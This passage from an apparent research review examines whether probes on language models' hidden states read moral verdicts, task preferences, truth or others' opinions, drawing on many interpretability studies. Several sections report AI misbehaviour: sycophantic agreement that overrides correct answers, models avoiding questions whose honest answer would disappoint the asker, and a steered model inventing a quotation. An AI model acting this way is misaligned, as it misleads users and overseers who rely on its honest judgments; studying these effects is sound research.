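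A research probe could have the same limitation. If it were trained to distinguish discussions of whether an approach is promising from neutral descriptions of methods, it would learn to detect that someone is evaluating research. It might score "debate is promising" and "debate is hopeless" equally high.

### How models produce a verdict

A probe can show that a verdict is readable from a hidden state, but not how the model produced it. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the components that produce moral verdicts and asked whether they are specific to morality. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", those components could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally".

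To distinguish between these explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, where one phrase is better than the other by a particular standard.

| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
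| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 on which the annotators mostly confirmed both the category and the better version. On a scale from 0 to 3, moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs for the other four standards.

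Liga and colleagues then added "is" or "is morally" to each phrase and had 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, predict the next word. A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "justified", minus the total for 14 negative ones. The model's preference is the difference in score between the two versions of a pair.

They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of a later one. To find out what a head contributes, they copied its output from one prompt into another:

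1. Run the model on the better version and save the output of each head.
2. Run it on the worse version and note the score.
3. Run the worse version again with one head's output replaced by the saved one.
4. Record the change in score as that head's effect, and repeat for every other head.

Suppose "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it is" scores −0.10, and copying one head's output from the "Verifying" version raises the score to 0.04, an effect of 0.14. If the absolute effects of all the heads add up to 1.40, this head's share is 0.14 / 1.40 = 10%. Liga and colleagues compared shares because almost every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on their original descriptive controls, so comparing raw effects would have classified nearly all of them as moral heads.

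In each model, Liga and colleagues picked ten heads that stood out on an earlier set of moral pairs and measured their combined share on new pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, their share should have been larger for moral pairs than for pairs involving the other four standards. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. They had decided in advance not to call the heads specific to moral content if the ratio fell between 0.8 and 1.25. Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they weren't just responding to that word.

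Disabling the ten heads by replacing their outputs with averages gave a similar result. With "morally" in the prompt, the typical model lost 23% of its preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs for the other standards. On 400 actions from ETHICS, which Liga and colleagues hadn't written, disabling the heads also removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable actions, compared with 1% to 3% for random sets of ten heads.

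The ten heads also contribute to judgments that aren't about conduct. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Their share was somewhat smaller on pairs about things, such as harvests. "Evaluation circuit", the name Liga and colleagues use, therefore fits better than "moral circuit".

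A probe trained on right and wrong may well track general evaluation, not only moral evaluation. Liga and colleagues calculated a difference-of-means direction from the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs. Adding this direction made all 14 models rate moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favourably. Its cosine similarity with a direction calculated from the moral pairs alone was 0.72 to 0.94.

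### Knowing the standard and using it

Yu and colleagues found separate directions for different moral concerns. This need not conflict with a shared circuit, because a model can represent which standard applies and still use the same components to reach a verdict. When Liga and colleagues had the models complete "[phrase] is a matter of", each model gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five standards.

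This information has only a small effect on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues estimated which direction in the hidden states makes moral words more likely later on. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the models. Preferences on the other pairs fell by less or not at all.

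A linear classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time, even though the heads treated all the standards alike. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads. So even if a probe could tell whether a model was judging a proposal as elegant or as well supported, that wouldn't show that the distinction affected the model's rating.

Labels based on a word in the prompt can also mislead. Liga and colleagues broke hidden states into component features and selected those that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of the selected features detected the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" at 70% to 99% of their level for moral phrases, and much more weakly when the prompt left the word out.

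### From checking a statistic to judging a proposal

The epistemic pairs, which concern reasoning and evidence, are the closest of these to research judgments. The ten heads had about the same role in them as in the moral pairs. If this extends to research, a direction learned from moral labels might carry some information about whether a model rates a proposal well. But it wouldn't show which standard the model used, because a proposal could score high for being kind, prudent or elegant, or for having good evidence behind it.

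The standards also overlap. When the models named the wrong standard, a common mistake was to confuse epistemic and moral. The two are easy to confuse because someone who cites an unchecked statistic may be both careless and unfair to readers. Similarly, people may call safety research "promising" partly because they admire its purpose.

The selection of the pairs limits what they can show about such mixed cases. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better, and the 15 pairs that Liga and colleagues rejected each had a second standard that seemed as relevant as the intended one. A pair based on "Debate is promising" would probably have divided the annotators, because experts disagree about it, and been rejected, because it involves several standards at once.

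Checking a statistic is good practice whether or not the project is worth doing. None of the epistemic pairs requires a model to estimate an approach's chance of success, weigh a partial tool against a complete solution, or compare two uses of the same money. A model could prefer "verifying" to "trusting" simply because advice to check facts is common in its training data. When the model judges research, the shared heads might carry the result of a complicated judgment computed by other components, or it might use some other method.

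The format of the judgment matters too. Most of these experiments read verdicts from words like "good" and "wrong". When Liga and colleagues instead had the model choose between the two versions, labeled A and B, disabling the ten heads still reduced the typical model's preference by more than 20%. But disabling these heads had a larger effect than disabling every random set of ten in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and seven for the other pairs. In Baig and colleagues' test of research taste, models also choose between two proposals, so their choices may depend less on this circuit.

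Unlike training a probe, copying a head's output doesn't require an answer key, because it traces a preference the model already has. Researchers could therefore use it on disputed comparisons, such as "Funding debate this year is" and "Funding monitoring this year is", treating whichever phrase the model scores higher as the better version. If the ten heads accounted for their usual share of the preference, that would suggest the model was using its general evaluation circuit, but it wouldn't show that the preference was correct.

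A real proposal also comes with far more context than a short phrase, and context can change a model's moral judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which the only way to prevent harm is to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family members, without changing the available actions or main outcomes. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that strongly favoured following the rule in the original dilemma shifted about as much as the others.

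People's judgments shifted too. In a survey of 132 people, turning strangers into family had the largest effect (12 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8 points), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a weak predictor of whether its judgments would shift in the same cases as theirs. A probe that matches human verdicts on the short, clear-cut actions in ETHICS could therefore differ from them when the descriptions are more detailed.

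Sauter and Schirmer were able to strengthen or suppress these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering along the average difference between hidden states for the altered and original dilemmas. The same method could help test a research probe. Researchers could add a vivid account of an AI accident to a proposal without changing its odds of success or its likely benefits, then compare the probe's scores for the two versions. A large change would suggest that the score partly reflects how the proposal is presented. It is harder to decide whether the change was a mistake, since an evaluator might reasonably take the account as a reminder of how much is at stake.

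## Preferences: reading what a model favours

The labels for a preference probe come from the model's own choices, so people don't have to decide which answers are right, as they do for factual and moral probes. Researchers offer the model many pairs of options, estimate how strongly it favours each option, and train a probe to predict that strength from the hidden states. For an expressivist, these are the right labels for studying the model's own attitude.

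### From choices to utilities

The method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour an option because of its position.

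They then fitted a utility to each option, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Models don't always choose the same way, so the method treats each utility as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Fitting means finding the values of μ and σ² that make the observed choices most probable.

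Suppose a model chooses between designing a debate experiment, summarising an interpretability paper and reformatting a table of monitoring results. It sees each pair 100 times, 50 in each order. With every σ² held at 0.5, the bottom of the formula equals 1, and utilities of 1.5 for designing, 1.0 for summarising and 0 for reformatting fit these invented choices:

| Pair | Times the model chose the first task | Difference in utility | Predicted probability |
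|---|---|---|---|
| Designing or summarising | 69 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Summarising or reformatting | 84 of 100 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Designing or reformatting | 93 of 100 | 1.5 | 0.93 |

The first two rows determine the differences between the utilities, so the third row tests whether the utilities fit the model's choices. If the model had chosen designing over reformatting only 40 times, its preferences would have formed a cycle, and no utilities would have fitted them well.

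Adding 10 to all three utilities would leave every prediction unchanged. A utility of 1.5 therefore means only that the model favours the task over others in the set. A probe trained on such numbers could rank research approaches but couldn't show whether any of them is worth pursuing.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes in the largest models they tested. Linear probes could also predict the models' utilities from hidden states, more accurately in larger models. They concluded from these results that models have coherent value systems.

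Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting utilities to a fixed list of options is too easy a test. They took 100 of the same outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without written reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but it shows that a utility that fits well can still be a poor guide to slightly different options.

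### A direction for preferred tasks

The most detailed study of a preference probe is by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting a utility to each task, they trained a linear probe to predict it:

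predicted utility = w·h + b

This is the truth probe's formula without the sigmoid, because the label is now a number instead of a class. The hidden state h comes from the end of a prompt containing a single task, with no mention of a choice. The probe therefore has to predict the model's preference from how the model processes that task alone.

On new tasks, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. Gilg and colleagues also held out one topic at a time, for example by training a probe without any mathematical tasks and then using it to rank them. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

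A probe could score well by recognising kinds of task that the model favours. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector summarising its content. The probes trained on the models' own hidden states did better, and by a wider margin when a topic was held out of training.

The comparison depends on how strong this baseline is. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a small encoder, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on held-out topics, against 0.82 for Gemma. A reader objected that the encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too small for a fair comparison. The author replied with results from a much larger encoder, which did almost as well as hidden states from the version of Gemma that had not been trained as an assistant. Those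 hidden states had reached 0.63. Much of the preference can therefore be predicted from what the task is about.

Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing what the model favours. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and measured how much the model's choices and the probe's scores changed. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. They also gave the model ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that interest had the largest rise in probe score out of 50 tasks.

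They then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Across the range of steering strengths, the probability of choosing the first task went from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the range after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

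Two further experiments limit what we can conclude from the steering. In a pilot with ten pairs on Qwen, the same method moved the probability by at most 0.06 at a similar strength and by at most 0.17 at much greater strengths, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's hidden states, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so the direction can override Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for making them.

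### Whose preferences the probe reads

By default, these models play a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make them play someone else. Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on the assistant's choices follows the change of persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a reply carrying out each request, and read the probe's score at the end of each reply.

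With the default assistant, Gemma's scores for harmful conversations averaged 4.52 below those for harmless ones. When the prompt described a cruel character who enjoys suffering, the harmful conversations scored 1.15 above the harmless ones. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. The reversal was clear only at the end of Gemma's replies. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not change sign.

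The probe also gave some information about other personas' choices. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities separately for seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel character. If the probe trained on the assistant only predicted what the assistant would choose, its scores should match another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities match them.

| | Correlation with the cruel persona's utilities |
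|---|---|
| The assistant's utilities | −0.146 |
| The assistant-trained probe, on the cruel persona's hidden states | +0.243 |

The probe beat this baseline for every pair of personas, whichever one it was trained on. The improvement for the cruel persona is small, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in its utilities. It may also depend on details of the method, because a similar probe in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had a correlation of −0.16 with the same persona's utilities.

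Probe transfer nearly vanished in Qwen when the persona came from training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of the model to be sadistic, and probes moved between it and the ordinary assistant had correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. Probes did transfer to trained characters on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Still, someone using a preference probe on a newly trained model would have to measure that model's choices again before trusting the scores.

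### Why true statements score higher

The probe trained on task choices also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues used 500 of each, all commonsense claims that both models judged correctly, and put each in a prompt asking the model to say it. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

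This result fits other evidence that truth and value share a direction, but a simpler explanation is that an assistant trained to be honest disfavours stating falsehoods. With a prompt describing Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. The reversal matches the persona's preference for false statements. A probe for truth should have kept the statements in the same order, because their truth had not changed.

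A high preference score and a high truth score on a research judgment such as "debate is promising" may not be independent evidence, because both could come from the model favouring statements that its current persona would make.

### How a preference probe can look too accurate

Preference labels can also come from people, in which case the probe's target is human approval. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a model's hidden states reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer that runs the same stack of layers four times for each token. The first version of the study reported 95.2% accuracy, but Kirin has since withdrawn that result and measured everything again.

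| What read the hidden states | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network comparing two replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The neural network had mostly learned to pick whichever reply came first. In the original test, the preferred reply always came first, so the network scored 94.9%. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

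Scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other cancels out the network's bias toward the first reply. Suppose a positive score means the network picks the first reply, and the score is 1.1 with the preferred reply first and 1.5 with that reply second. The original test would count the 1.1 as correct. But half the difference, (1.1 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.2, is negative, so the network slightly favours the other reply once the bias is removed.

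The linear probes had a different problem. Each pair of replies produced two examples, and Kirin split the examples at random, so one could be in the training data and the other in the test data. For the probe on differences, the second example was the exact negative of the first, so a probe that had learned one automatically got the other right. For the probe on single replies, the two examples shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that had learned to link the conversation to one label got the other example wrong. This pushed its accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

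A second version of the study fixed both problems but introduced another. It cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies were, which made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical. Another 34 pairs were already identical. Counting all 649 as errors lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5%. The corrected figures are still better than the 52% to 53% from simple rules such as picking the longer reply, so the hidden states contain some information about human preference.

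Gilg and colleagues avoided the first two problems. Their probe scores one task at a time, so position can't bias the score, and they tested it on separate tasks with a separate round of choices. A comparison of research proposals would need the same precautions. If the data included several drafts of one proposal, all of them would have to go in either the training set or the test set. If two drafts differed only in their final results, the probe's input would have to include the end of each draft.

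Even an accurate preference probe may not show why one option was preferred. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, give the example of two answers about mitochondria, where the preferred one is both more accurate and shorter. The preference label doesn't show which quality mattered, so they used separate labels for correctness, verbosity and four other qualities. Preferences between research proposals would have the same problem, because importance, rigour and clear writing would all affect a single label.

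### What models choose for

A model's choices depend on more than the value of the work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models pick tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and the tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also favoured well-written questions, and all 20 avoided questions that required ethical judgments.

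They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The effect size implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time.

A preference probe could seem to measure research quality when it doesn't. Suppose a model chooses which of two proposals to review, and it avoids the weaker one because an honest review would disappoint its author. The weaker proposal gets a lower utility, so when a probe is trained on these choices, its scores match expert reviewers' judgments. But the probe would also give a low score to an excellent proposal whose author had asked for harsh criticism of a favourite idea.

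Choosing an outcome also doesn't show that a model will work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices. They then told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is about chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test whether models do better work on tasks they favour, so their result may not apply to the tasks that Gilg and colleagues studied.

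### Choosing the work, rating it and expecting it to succeed

A preference probe has a clearer target than a probe trained to detect whether research is "promising". Its score estimates which task the active persona would choose, and researchers can check it by offering the choice. But a persona's preference for a task doesn't show that the task is worth doing. The mathematician persona in Gilg and colleagues' study, whose prompt describes a love of proofs and impatience with anything that lacks a definite answer, would presumably rather prove a theorem about debate than run a trial with human judges, even if the trial would do more for AI oversight.

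An approach could score highly for at least three reasons. The model might favour working on it, rate it highly as research, or expect it to succeed. Researchers could separate these by collecting three sets of labels for the same proposals. The first would record which project the model chooses when it has to do the work, the second which project it would fund for someone else, and the third the probability it gives that the project will meet a stated goal by a stated date. Only the third set could later be checked against events.

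Models may use some of the same internal mechanisms to choose between tasks and to rate them. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering Gemma along the direction for task choice also moved its stated ratings of single tasks from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". Steering had this effect when applied at the start of the model's reply, but not when applied to the words of the task. Gemma was rating tasks as things to do, so the result doesn't show that the direction would affect a judgment of scientific merit.

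Editing a proposal in ways that should affect the three attitudes differently would be a more direct test.

| Change to a proposal for a debate experiment | Choosing to do the work | Rating the research | Forecasting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 500 transcripts to label by hand | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Add a successful pilot study | May not change | Rises | Rises |
| Show that another method already solves the problem | May not change | Falls | Little change |

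The table lists the results we would expect from an evaluator who keeps the three questions separate. A model might mix them, and its answers would show this. For example, it might lower its forecast when the labelling is added because it expects tired labellers to make mistakes. We should therefore compare the probe's scores with the model's three sets of answers to the edited proposals as well as with the table. A score that falls when the labelling is added but stays the same after the successful pilot is a poor reason to fund the experiment, however well the probe predicts which tasks the model will choose.

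## Opinions: the model's own, someone else's, or the one expected

When a model reviews a proposal, the prompt often includes other people's opinions of it. The author praises the idea, a survey may report what the field thinks, and the user may want a particular answer. Tracking these opinions helps a model predict text, so a probe that separates "promising" from "unpromising" proposals could be detecting any of them.

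Suppose a user attaches a proposal for an experiment on debate and writes: "The author rates this approach 9 out of 10 for promise. In a survey of oversight researchers, the most common rating was 3. I told my funder it was a 7, and I hope you'll back me up. What would you give it?" The prompt involves at least four opinions.

| Whose opinion | What it is | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The rating the model gives when the prompt contains only the proposal | 5 |
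| The author's | The rating that the proposal's author gives | 9 |
| The field's | The most common rating among researchers | 3 |
| The expected answer | The rating the user hopes to hear | 7 |

If the model answers 6, it could be shifting its own rating of 5 towards the 7 the user wants, or averaging the author's 9 with the survey's 3. We can't tell which from the answer, or from a probe trained to predict the answer.

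This definition of the model's own opinion is rough. A survey is evidence, so a model that lowers its rating after reading one may have changed its own opinion. "Own" also has to mean the default assistant's, because the preferences Gilg and colleagues measured changed with the persona.

For "Paris is in France", all four opinions agree, so training on such statements gives a probe no reason to prefer one.

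### A character's belief and the facts

Stories about mistaken characters can help distinguish a model's own opinion from someone else's. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk before a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" gets one label for whether Noor believes it and another for whether it is true, and the two labels conflict when Noor misses the swap.

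Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it. The truth probes succeeded on many heads. Most of the belief probes did no better than the baseline, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers passed 80% accuracy.

The model itself answered only 33% of questions about mistaken characters correctly. Steering it towards "true for the character, false in fact" raised this to 66%, but accuracy on characters who weren't mistaken fell from 95% to 85%. The model therefore encodes a character's beliefs separately from the facts, at least in simple stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports later evidence that representations of the facts are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

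### Searching for beliefs without labels

The label-free method of Burns and colleagues, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), might seem to avoid the problem, because nobody has to decide whose opinion the labels record. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is debate promising? Yes" and "Is debate promising? No". It then rescales the hidden states of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to make this loss as small as possible across all pairs:

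loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

Here p_yes and p_no are the probe's scores for the two texts. The squared difference is a consistency term, which is 0 when the scores add up to 1. The other part is a confidence term, which gives a probe that always returns 0.5 a loss of 0.25 per pair instead of 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. The proof takes a few lines. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be anything, such as whether the proposal's author lives in Paris. Define a probe by p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h. Then:

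- **Consistency:** h − (1 − (1 − h)) = h − h = 0.
- **Confidence:** one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the smaller of them is 0.
- **Answer:** CCS averages p_yes and 1 − p_no, which gives (h + h) / 2 = h.

The probe has zero loss, but its output for "Is debate promising?" depends only on whether the author lives in Paris. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe might be unable to compute the feature from the hidden states, or training may pick out a different feature.

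Which feature a probe finds seems to depend mostly on how prominent the feature is. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes with parts of the loss removed. On statements about cities, the full method got 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone got 98%, and the consistency term alone got only 70%. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary most. The method's accuracy therefore comes mostly from searching for prominent features and owes little to the consistency requirement, which makes the method look like a search for beliefs.

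### Finding Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS probes can, in practice, find features other than the intended one. They had the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla process film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, many CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%.

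They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes mostly learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states contained the right answer, but the CCS objective did not favor it.

It is less clear whose opinion the probes found. The prompt describes Alice as an expert and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Alice's view, the majority view and the expected answer are therefore the same in every example. The probes might not have tracked an opinion at all. Both texts in a pair include Alice's opinion, so it can't produce opposite scores by itself. The texts do differ in whether the final word matches Alice's word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may only detect whether the two words are the same.

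Another experiment, in which the task was to choose a text's topic from two options, left Alice's opinion unstated. In the worked examples, Alice, an anti-capitalist, always avoided the answer "company". On new texts about companies, nearly half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did relatively well on other topics. Word matching can't explain this result as easily. But each text ended with a report of what "Alice says", so a probe that tracked whether that report was true would also have favoured Alice's answer.

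*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) did not replicate this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes identified companies correctly, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason is size, since a 7-billion-parameter model may represent an implied opinion less clearly. The accuracy of Mistral's written answers did fall from 96% to 39% on companies, although it also fell from 98% to 62% on other topics. The probes were therefore closer to the facts than the written answers were.

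Cluster-Norm, their correction for distracting features, works in four steps:

1. Average the two hidden states in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between them, including which answer is true.
2. Group similar averages into clusters. Pairs in which Alice says "positive" should end up together.
3. Rescale the hidden states separately within each cluster, again treating the two kinds of text separately. In a cluster where Alice always says "positive", every text ending in "positive" matches Alice's word, so subtracting the average removes the match.
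4. Train the probe as before.

Stating Alice's opinion in the prompt raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.56 to 0.77, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained with labels. A simpler label-free method barely improved, from 0.68 to 0.69.

Laurito and colleagues say that Cluster-Norm can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. In one test, they presented the answers as coming from a Professor Smith, who had been told to avoid common myths. This raised CCS accuracy from 0.66 to 0.76 without Cluster-Norm and from 0.65 to 0.76 with it. Cluster-Norm also works only if the unwanted opinion splits the texts into visible groups. A survey result in the prompt might do that, but what a model learned in training about debate's reputation might not.

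### A view held or a view described

Political opinion is like research opinion in that informed people disagree and models are trained on text from all sides. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) gave three 7-billion-parameter models the opening "In 2019, [name] said that" for 552 US lawmakers. They trained a probe on each attention head to predict a score based on the lawmaker's voting record, from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). In each model, the best probe's ranking of new lawmakers had a correlation of about 0.85 with their ranking by score. Without retraining, the probes also ranked news outlets by political slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they hadn't just memorised lawmakers' scores.

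The labels in this experiment describe the lawmaker, so the probe's target is a view that the model attributes to somebody. For example, when Mistral wrote an essay on immigration, one head's score was liberal while the essay set out supporters' arguments and conservative once it turned to opponents' arguments. The score seems to follow the view being described, since a writer can summarise both sides without changing their own view partway through. Kim and colleagues, however, describe such probes as monitoring the stance a model implicitly adopts.

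Steering gives some evidence that the direction is linked to views the model expresses as its own. Kim and colleagues had the models continue "Regarding [issue], I believe that" while they pushed the most predictive heads in one direction. Stronger pushes towards the conservative end produced more conservative statements, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.61 between the strength of the push and the rated slant. This could mean that the direction represents the model's own view, or that the push makes the model write in a conservative's voice.

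Results from another political probe fit the second explanation better. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress, with an AUROC of 0.945. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the model's completion of "Medicare for All would". When steered to the right, the model invented a quotation from a Republican congressman, which is closer to imitating a side than to holding its views. The completion still criticised the policy after the direction was removed, so any leaning the model has isn't confined to that direction.

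In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained probes on liberal and conservative texts. The best attention head in Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 0.90. They then steered 256 heads and tested the model's agreement with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. Its answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions, and directions learned from English also worked in four other languages. The test is meant to measure the model's opinion, but the probe's labels record the view that a text expresses. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a similar inference when it uses directions learned from contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements to detect a model's own opinions.

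Researchers would need to check whether a probe trained on enthusiastic and sceptical reviews of research tracks the model's own opinion or the one under discussion. They could have the model write a balanced summary of the arguments for and against debate as a research direction, and read the probe's score at every token. If the score rises through the supporters' arguments and falls through the critics', the probe is tracking the opinion under discussion.

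### How a user's opinion enters

A user's opinion can also change what the model says even when the reply doesn't attribute that opinion to anyone. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens, using science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

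They copied the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it. Copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. In a control that swapped the letters of two answers and stated no opinion, copying had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

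A few early attention heads encoded the user's opinion. Probes on those heads could recover the answer the user had named, but largely not the correct one. Heads in later layers encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. Disabling the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly, although in two other models the signal was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

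If research judgments work the same way, a probe could detect the expected answer at one place in the model and the reply it is about to give at another. The model's own verdict might be hard to find at either place. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examined the answer each layer would give if the model stopped there, and found that the model formed no strong preference for the correct answer when the user had stated a wrong one. The verdict could still be present in a form this method misses, since Ying and colleagues could not detect sycophantic lies with ordinary truth probes but could with probes trained on labelled examples.

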